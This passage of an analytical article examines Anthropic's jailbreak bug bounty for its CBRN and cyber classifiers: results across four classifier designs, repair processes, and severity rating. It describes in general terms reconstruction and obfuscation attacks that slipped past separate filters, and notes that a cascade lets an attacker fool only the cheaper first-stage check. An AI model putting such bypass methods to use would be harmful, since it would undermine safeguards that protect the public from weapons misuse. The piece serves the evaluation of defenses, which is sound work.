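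Payments at the time ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, slightly above the announced maximum. Anthropic calculated that a skilled red teamer who needed 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour, a rate that applies only to those who succeed.

Anthropic also tested how much one successful jailbreak would help a novice. It gave 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model plus a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red teamer. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, and the group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only internet search.

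This result is encouraging for Anthropic, but groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The jailbreak group also had technical trouble at the start and got an extra day to make up for it. Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might not degrade the model's answers as much.

The continuing program has been busier than the early rounds. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that the program had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025, and that it generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change to the classifiers. The report lists a maximum reward of $45,000, while the public terms dated a month later list $35,000. The reason for the difference is unclear.

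### Four systems and their results

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published figures for this period, comparing four successive classifier systems that participants had attacked. In each campaign, participants tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. The researchers' main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that succeed on at least six of the questions) per thousand queries.

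| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Refusals of production traffic | Relative computing cost | Universal jailbreaks found by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output filters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 | One, after 100 hours |
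| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 | None at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's |
| Production-grade system with activation probes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 | None at half the detail |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system. Cunningham and colleagues give no total for the other three systems, so readers cannot compare the four by hours spent per vulnerability.

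The researchers don't date the campaigns either, so they can be matched to the announced rounds only by inference from the model each system guarded. The last-generation system guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the classifiers did in the May 2025 round. The campaign on the exchange classifier probably belongs to the program that began on 22 May, because it used Opus 4. The cascade also guarded Opus 4, but Anthropic built part of it from Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model, so that campaign probably took place well into the second half of 2025. The production-grade campaign must have ended by January 2026.

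The match for the last generation is the least certain. The May round lasted at most 18 days, so 695,000 queries would mean at least 38,600 a day. At the production-grade campaign's pace of about 114 queries an hour, that would take over 300 hours of work a day. Participants may have used scripts, or the total may include other testing on the same model.

The production-grade system refuses about 32% fewer queries than the last-generation system in the table, but more than the cascade did. Out of a million queries, the last-generation system would refuse about 730, the cascade 360 and the production-grade system 500. Anthropic announced a larger fall of 87% from the original classifiers, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was the rise in refusals that the chemical-weapons filters caused in a sample of 5,000 conversations in the 2025 paper.

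### Why one filter replaced two

The last-generation system kept the design of the 2025 paper, with an input filter built from Claude Haiku 3.5 and an output filter from a smaller internal model. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past it. In a reconstruction attack, the participant breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the participant gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words.

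Both kinds exploit the separation between the filters. Suppose bread were the forbidden subject, and a user got the model to call flour "sand" and the oven "the beach". A bread recipe would then read like advice about sand and the beach, and a filter that checked only the answer would probably not stop it. Someone who saw both the message and the answer could work out that it was a recipe.

An exchange classifier checks both the user's message and the model's answer. It first examines the message alone. As the model writes, the classifier re-examines the message and the answer so far after each batch of tokens. Reprocessing the whole conversation each time would take a lot of compute, but the classifier can store and reuse its earlier computations.

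Cunningham and colleagues used their existing input filter to check whole exchanges, because it already did this well without special training, and they dropped the output filter for simplicity. They expected the change to help against reconstruction attacks too, because the reassembled text often resembles the ciphers that the input filter had learned to block. The change required 50% more compute, because a model the size of Haiku now checked the answers that a smaller model had checked before.

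Judging by the table, this appears to have worked. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability for every 53,000 queries against the last generation and one for every 113,000 against the exchange classifier. The number of jailbreaks that passed all eight questions fell from four to one, though the exchange classifier received only a third as many queries. The 100 hours for that one jailbreak is the participant's own estimate.

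Disguises also make a model's answers worse. The researchers tested Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Guessing among the four options would get about 25%, so the model lost most of its margin over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second. The researchers worry about better disguises because of this gap between the two attacks.

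### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier was too expensive to be the final design, so Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. They built the larger one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small one from an internal model that costs about a third as much.

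The arrangement saves money because a false alarm by the small classifier does no harm to the user. It only triggers a second check, so the researchers could make the small classifier very sensitive. It passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. If checking everything with the larger classifier costs 1 unit, the cascade costs

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43,$$

and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of that. With newer models and more efficient software as well, the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Its discovery rate was almost the same, although the average time to find a high-risk vulnerability was 33 hours, shorter than for the exchange classifier.

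In a cascade, however, an exchange that gets past the small classifier never reaches the larger one, so an attacker only has to fool the weaker model. Cunningham and colleagues tried to prevent this by setting the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. That protects against attacks that resemble the known ones. They don't say which classifier failed in the five attacks that succeeded.

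### Reading the model's activations

The small classifier still had to run on all traffic, so it accounted for most of the compute used for classification. For the production-grade system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe on the guarded model itself. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations at every layer. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the text appears. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers calculate that a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

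A raw score for each token is too jumpy to use, because a single odd word could end a harmless conversation. If $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, and $W$ and $b$ for the learned weights, the researchers average the scores over the last $M = 16$ tokens during training:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right).$$

They also changed the training penalty. The 2025 output filter paid a penalty at every position for failing to predict the verdict on the finished answer. This causes trouble when a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same words, because the filter then learns to be half suspicious of an innocent opening. For the probe, Cunningham and colleagues weight each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

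$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights concentrate. Suppose an answer has only three positions, with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3. The third gets 99.8% of the weight. If the answer is harmful, the probe is penalized very little for rating the opening harmless. If the answer is harmless, the probe receives nearly the full penalty for its one confident false alarm, which is appropriate because a single alarm can cut off the conversation.

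The researchers tested a probe on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku-based classifier's worked best. Their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each caught some attacks the other missed. The test counted an attack as blocked if a classifier flagged the answer at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared. Cunningham and colleagues note that this may understate the attackers' success.

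In the production-grade system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. On the scale used for the cascade, this uses about 0.055 units of computing instead of 0.43, which matches the reported eightfold reduction. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computing if it ran on Opus 4 traffic.

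The probe now decides which exchanges get further screening, as the small classifier did in the cascade, so an attack it rates as harmless is not checked again. Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes much more easily than its internal representations. That is plausible, but the evidence from human attackers so far comes from a single campaign, which found one high-risk vulnerability.

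### Whether the newer systems are harder to break

Cunningham and colleagues call the production-grade system the most robust of the four. Its discovery rate is the lowest, but it also received the fewest queries. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would yield about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. By the Poisson formula, which describes the number of rare independent events, the chance of finding one or none would be

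$$e^{-1.74}(1 + 1.74) \approx 48\%.$$

The result is therefore about what one would expect from a system no better than the cascade. Even at the last generation's rate, which would yield 3.7 on average, the chance of one or none is about 12%.

These figures are calculated as if the older systems' rates were known exactly, but those rates also come from small counts. A fairer test is to assume that two systems are equally hard to break and calculate how often chance alone would give the newer system such a small share of the vulnerabilities, given its share of the queries.

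| Comparison | Vulnerabilities and queries | Chance of a result at least this favorable to the newer system if both were equally strong |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier and last generation | 2 in 226,000; 13 in 695,000 | 25% |
| Cascade and last generation | 5 in 569,000; 13 in 695,000 | 11% |
| Production-grade system and last generation | 1 in 198,000; 13 in 695,000 | 15% |
| Production-grade system and cascade | 1 in 198,000; 5 in 569,000 | 51% |
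| Three newer systems together and last generation | 8 in 993,000; 13 in 695,000 | 4.5% |

No single newer system is clearly better than the last generation. Together, the newer systems probably are, with a rate less than half as high. That result is borderline, because the 4.5% covers only differences in their favor, and including differences in both directions would roughly double it.

There is no real evidence that the production-grade system is stronger than the cascade. If its true rate were 0.005 per thousand queries and the cascade's 0.009, detecting the difference with 80% reliability would take roughly 7.6 million queries against each system, and the four campaigns together had fewer than 1.7 million. The evidence better supports the claim that Anthropic cut compute by a factor of about 40 from the exchange classifier without an obvious loss of protection.

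The calculation assumes that the vulnerabilities are independent, but some probably aren't. A participant who finds one weakness can build several attacks on it, and according to the risk report, many known jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the last generation came from, say, four underlying weaknesses, the evidence would be much weaker than it appears in the table.

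The researchers also note that the attack on the production-grade system took 30 hours, the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But that system had only one vulnerability, so its minimum is the time of a single attack. The cascade had five, and the fastest of five attacks will usually be quicker than a single one. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such measures depend heavily on the amount of testing, so they prefer the discovery rate.

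### What changed between the campaigns

Besides chance, changes to the test also complicate the comparison. Anthropic revised the questions, the rewards and the help for participants before the cascade campaign, so the last generation and the exchange classifier faced one version of the test, and the cascade and the production-grade system faced another. The rules were the same within each pair, but the table gives 25% and 51% for those two comparisons.

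These changes could have made the newer systems look either stronger or weaker than they are. Pay also stayed low overall, despite the higher maximum. If the one high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade campaign had earned the full $35,000, that payment would have averaged about $20 per hour of participants' work, though attacks on fewer questions may also have earned something.

The guarded model also changed, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't believe this mattered much, because the 2025 paper had found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is. A more capable model might still make the newer systems' task harder when answers are disguised. It can follow complicated instructions with fewer mistakes, so more of its useful content might survive the disguise.

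A campaign with more automation would have a lower discovery rate even if the classifiers hadn't improved, because scripts can send thousands of slight variations on one failed idea. Leaving out users who weren't red-teaming doesn't solve this problem.

### The experts outside the bounty

The cascade's result on universal jailbreaks is not comparable with those of the other three systems because the thresholds differ. The five universal jailbreaks against the two older systems needed to produce answers with only half the detail of an unguarded model's, and the claim for the production-grade system uses the same threshold. The claim for the cascade rules out only jailbreaks whose answers are about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

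The cascade's record is also worse than the bounty figures suggest, because outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote, but they don't identify the experts or say how many jailbreaks there were, how long the work took, how detailed the answers were, or whether the same people attacked the production-grade system.

That footnote is relevant to how Anthropic first presented the cascade. In the version of the abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Cunningham and colleagues describe the cascade as the production-grade system and claim that no attack on it got answers to all eight questions comparable in detail to an undefended model's. The published abstract uses the same sentence about the system with probes. The claim in the ICLR version isn't false, because it covers only the testing that the researchers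 describe, but a reader could easily have concluded that nobody had beaten the cascade.

Government testers have had similar success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the American and British AI institutes found universal jailbreaks, one of which led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. The restructuring may have been the move to exchange classifiers, which address attacks of that general type, though Anthropic doesn't say so there. On 17 February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a fully automated method of developing universal jailbreaks, which it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

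These results suggest that the bounty measures what part-time attackers can do, and that salaried specialists with good tools can do more. A lone novice is unlikely to match them. But a method that experts have automated is easier to repeat than one that depends on their judgment, so the effort needed could fall quickly if the tools spread.

Anthropic's later statements are consistent with this because they make narrower claims. In its February 2026 risk report, the company said it had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, meaning one that an internet search would turn up. The same passage acknowledges that the bounty and outside red teamers had found jailbreaks privately. In June 2026, Willison (2026) observed that Anthropic still claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, and that it had classified the jailbreak that prompted the US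 government's response as potentially narrow. Both claims could be true while people with private methods were bypassing the safeguards.

### Failures around the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs created effective jailbreaks during both development and red-teaming, as one such bug had in 2024. They recommend testing the complete system in every environment where it runs.

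Participants can detect such errors only on the access route that Anthropic gives them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company did not run the blocking classifiers on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people used those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges, nearly 80 times the number of queries in all four campaigns. They were not anonymous members of the public, and the lack of a filter doesn't mean that anyone asked for weapons information. But for most of the program's first year on live models, bounty participants were looking for ways past a filter that another group of users didn't have, and they could not have discovered this through their own access.

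## How the bounty fits Anthropic's other safeguards, and its extension to cybersecurity

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, it expected people to sometimes get past the classifiers. The bounty is one of several ways the company can find out when they do.

### The layers around the classifiers

Anthropic turned the protections on as a precaution, although it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed them. It kept the option of loosening them if further tests showed that the model fell short of the CBRN threshold. For models that reach the threshold, its Responsible Scaling Policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as placing significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a CBRN weapon. It accepted that others might read the policy as also requiring protection against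 unlikely paths, or safeguards that never fail. The protections aren't meant to stop narrow jailbreaks or hide single facts that anyone can look up.

This reading depends on how long an attacker needs the model. Anthropic expects that a novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. If so, a jailbreak that Anthropic closes after two days does little harm, and noticing a failure quickly is almost as good as preventing it. Anthropic is less sure of its protection against someone who gets a good plan in one session and carries it out without further help from the model, because a fix would come too late.

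The table lists the layers as Anthropic described them in May 2025, with what Anthropic reported about each in its February 2026 risk report.

| Layer | Purpose | Reported in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Block harmful exchanges as they happen, in addition to the model's own refusals | Anthropic had changed them repeatedly, for robustness and cost |
| Offline monitoring | Search past traffic with stronger classifiers, which can be slower because no user is waiting | Anthropic had given it less priority |
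| Threat intelligence | Contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys | Contractors had found no universal jailbreaks |
| Vetted exemptions | Let trusted customers use the model without the classifiers | One life-sciences company could have up to 10,000; US government users with security clearances and a few hundred others also had them |
| Bug bounty | Pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks | More than 100 participants were active each month |

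Bounty participants can't test the exemptions, because someone who steals an exempt customer's access key has no filter to bypass. The contractors therefore look for leaked keys. In November 2025 Anthropic also began granting exemptions to individual employees of large organizations who could show a need, rather than to the whole organization.

Between the two reports, Anthropic became slightly less confident about some threats. In 2025 it thought an attacker was unlikely to find a strong universal jailbreak alone and keep it secret, because bounty participants or other red teamers would probably find the same one soon. In 2026 it called this "plausible". It added that extensive red-teaming had found only a limited number of such jailbreaks, and that many of them exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing the known ones might also block some that nobody had reported.

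This argument works only if people who find jailbreaks report them. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would compare its bounty payments with the black-market value of universal jailbreaks, and might raise the payments if they were too low. A finder could also sell a method before reporting it, and the buyer could use it until Anthropic fixed the weakness. The non-disclosure agreement forbids this, but Anthropic would find it hard to detect.

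### From a report to a new classifier

The 2025 report gives enough detail to reconstruct the usual response to a find:

1. Anthropic learns of a jailbreak from a bounty report, its contractors or other red teamers.
2. It considers whether the method is public, how universal it is and how good the answers are, what a fix would take, and how the fix would affect legitimate users.
3. It has language models write many variations on the attack, which it calls jailbreak proliferation.
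4. It trains a new classifier on these examples, which takes 30 to 40 minutes.
5. It evaluates the new classifier, which takes another one to two hours.
6. It deploys the classifier, which can add days.

Anthropic estimated that it could often make this kind of adjustment in one to ten days. If an attack exposed a fundamental weakness, the company might need a new architecture, which would take weeks to months. The move to exchange classifiers was a change of that size.

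Anthropic tested the quick method on about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 program. It split them by date, generated variations on the earlier half, trained a classifier on those and tested it on the later half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date was a good choice because it imitates a defender who has seen only past attacks. But the later prompts came from the same program, probably from many of the same people, and nobody had written them to beat the new classifier. Wrongful blocks on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more harmless biology examples in the training data would probably fix this.

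In February 2026, Anthropic said it had fixed every jailbreak found through the bounty and outside red-teaming except the most recent, which it was still working on. It said the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped and promised to return to the subject in its next risk report. It did not say how long the fixes took, and neither report describes how any one bounty find went from submission to repair.

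Speed matters because of a forecast that Anthropic made in 2025. It expected a strong, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Suppose public jailbreaks appear at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day, and each works for $D$ days before Anthropic fixes it. At least one is then available for a fraction of the time equal to

$$1 - e^{-\lambda D}.$$

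If repairs take five days and a new public jailbreak appears about every 47 days, one will be available about one day in ten. If repairs took 30 days and jailbreaks appeared at the same rate, one would be available about 47% of the time. By February 2026 Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak since the launch, so the forecast had held comfortably. This was because $\lambda$, the rate at which public jailbreaks appear, was low. Slow repairs would matter much more if public jailbreaks became common.

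### Jailbreaks in public and tests of the monitoring

Anthropic considers a public universal jailbreak the most important threat, because a novice could find it with an internet search and copy it. On the day it activated ASL-3, Anthropic therefore opened a public form for reporting such jailbreaks, but only those related to biological threats. The Anthropic page that links to the form mentions no reward. Someone who saw a jailbreak online did little work to find it, but a small payment might still bring in reports sooner.

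Anthropic has several channels for reporting public jailbreaks, although the standing program's terms include the aim of having "one central legitimate channel". Its security policy lists one e-mail address for jailbreak reports, its voluntary commitments statement gives another for safety issues, and cyber jailbreaks now have their own HackerOne program. Someone who finds a chemical-weapons jailbreak on a forum would have to work out that the biology form doesn't cover it.

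The bounty also lets Anthropic test its monitoring. In 2025 the company planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the system that participants attack, to see whether the classifiers detected successful attacks. This is a useful test because participants' reports show which attacks succeeded, and Anthropic can't know that for ordinary traffic.

The two sources could help estimate how many successful attacks both had missed. Suppose participants report 20 successful attacks in a month and the monitoring flags 30, including 15 of those reported. If reporting and flagging are independent, the monitoring has caught about 75% of all successful attacks, just as it caught 75% of the reported ones, so the total is about $30 / 0.75 = 40$. Anthropic knows of 35, so both have missed about five. The real number would probably be higher, because a well-disguised attack is harder for the monitoring to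 spot and its finder may also have reasons not to report it.

Neither report gives a detection rate. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because the results weren't actionable enough to make it a priority. The bounty terms published a month later still list testing Anthropic's monitoring as an aim. The terms may refer to other kinds of monitoring, or they may not have been updated to reflect the change. Either way, Anthropic now relies more on people to report jailbreaks, which makes the bounty more important.

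The ability to search past traffic was useful for the contractor platforms on which the classifiers had not run. According to The Next Web, a later review of those conversations flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought, and it corrected its February report, which had not treated the contractor platforms as a risk. That report describes regular tests in which Anthropic sends identical prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds to check that each blocks the same material, but those tests could not reveal a gap on a platform they didn't include.

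### From CBRN and cybersecurity to biology

The bounty's subject has narrowed since 2024. The original announcement named cybersecurity alongside CBRN, but Anthropic left cybersecurity out of the questions for the first round. When it closed the May 2025 round, Anthropic asked for reports of public jailbreaks only on biological threats, and the standing program has the same focus.

Anthropic's risk reasoning explains much of the focus on biology. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic said it expected the main threat to come from biological processes that take months, which is where a patient adviser would help a novice most. Concentrating on one subject also lets participants get to know it. But a method that works on biology questions may fail on chemistry questions, and vice versa, so the standing program provides little direct evidence about chemical weapons. It is less clear when the questions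 changed. Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures cover campaigns into late 2025 or early 2026, describe their eight questions as CBRN, while the February report describes the bounty's eight as biological.

### Why Anthropic opened a cyber program

Anthropic brought cybersecurity back into the bounty because of a dispute about a jailbreak it considered minor. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. SecurityWeek reported that the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have bypassed them. Separately, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to demonstrate an exploit. After the US government learned of the Amazon report, it imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model.

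Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique gave nobody a new ability. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. It classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. The government evidently took the Amazon report more seriously, at least at first. No agreed scale existed for rating the severity of jailbreaks, although software security has long had one for vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

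The episode is also the best-documented repair of a Claude jailbreak. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it gave no figure for variations on that technique. The classifier also wrongly blocks more requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. That period included negotiations and outside testing, so it isn't a good measure of how fast Anthropic can retrain a classifier.

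Anthropic announced the cyber program the same day. The announcement was addressed to "security researchers" and did not mention an entry test or reward. Anthropic also set up a team to monitor its main jailbreak submission channels around the clock. It said it would start on preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banking systems.

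The US government may see participants' findings. Anthropic has promised to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards so that government testers can check them. This might make a researcher outside the United States hesitate to submit a working attack, though the researchers whose reports matter most may think government involvement worthwhile.

### What the cyber classifiers should block

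To judge a submission, Anthropic first has to decide whether the model should have refused. This is harder in cybersecurity than for weapons questions, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware, malware and sabotage of power or water systems. They also aim to block high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, which professionals do every day, until Anthropic can better restrict these uses to people it trusts.

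Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous requests get through. Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches, should be blocked only occasionally, by mistake.

A jailbreak that reaches only into the safety margin gets the model to do something Anthropic would mostly have been willing to allow. Anthropic considers such jailbreaks minor and put the Amazon finding in this category. But with a larger margin, researchers will find more minor jailbreaks, and staff must read more reports to find a serious one.

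The boundaries also differ between models. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5 lets users at every access level look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more useful to attackers. Some requests that needed a jailbreak on Fable 5 are therefore allowed on Opus 5, so counts of cyber jailbreaks on the two models would not be comparable.

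### Rating the severity of a cyber jailbreak

Anthropic published a draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), after Fable 5 returned. It developed the scale with partners in Project Glasswing, through which selected organizations use its strongest model for defensive security. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among them. The scale has five levels, numbered from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informational, to CJS-4, for a critical one, with low, medium and high in between. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four criteria:

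| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
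| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public or very easy to find |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level, but a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. It can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, the lack of any near-term fix, and the possibility of combining the jailbreak with other known ones. Unreliable output lowers the score for capability gain, because an attacker then needs the expertise to tell good results from bad.

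Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have rated as serious. A jailbreak that let a model do essentially the same thing today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

IT Brief New Zealand picked out this shifting baseline as the important point, and it is also the most disputable part of the scale. By Anthropic's account, every capability shown in the Amazon finding was already available elsewhere, so the finding would probably have rated CJS-0 or close to it. That rating depends on which models count as widely available and who tests them. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would also become less severe on the day a rival released an equally capable model with weaker filters, even though attackers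 would then have more options. This is reasonable if the scale is meant for deciding how urgently Anthropic should fix its own model, but less suitable for a government worried about the total danger from all models.

The discoverability score would create a different problem if Anthropic used the scale to set rewards. A jailbreak scores zero on that criterion if the researcher reports it privately and keeps it secret, but scores higher if someone posts it online. That is reasonable for measuring danger but would be a bad basis for payment. Anthropic has proposed the scale only for setting its response and for communicating with governments and other companies, and has asked for criticism of the draft.

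### The bounty in current policy

The policy in force in May 2025 required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within an acceptable level of risk. It listed monitoring responses to "jailbreak bounties" as one way to review this. Anthropic also cited its bounty as evidence for two other requirements, on red-teaming and on defense in depth, the use of several layers of safeguards so that later ones catch what earlier ones miss.

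Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reorganized this framework in February around industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. The risk reports took over the content of the old safeguards report, so they are now the main place where Anthropic presents the bounty as evidence. The first report uses the bounty to support the claim that strong universal jailbreaks are rare. Under the standard it applies, which Anthropic recommends to all developers of such models, a developer should make "a strong case" that its safeguards are hard to jailbreak reliably. A developer could make that case with a bounty or other tests.

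The newer versions make outside scrutiny of that case more likely. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request external review of risk reports since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps a section on these reviews. Reviewers with enough access could examine the questions, grades and repair times that participants are not allowed to publish.

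Two system cards list a different kind of bounty, a "live bug bounty across surfaces," under prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. This bounty tests whether Claude can resist being turned against its user, so a high score would not show that its weapons classifiers work.

Anthropic also aims to develop red-teaming methods that outperform the hundreds of people in its bounty. If automated attacks reach that level, Anthropic could test every new classifier before release as rigorously as a dedicated bounty round does now, and human participants would be most useful for finding attacks that the automated methods miss.
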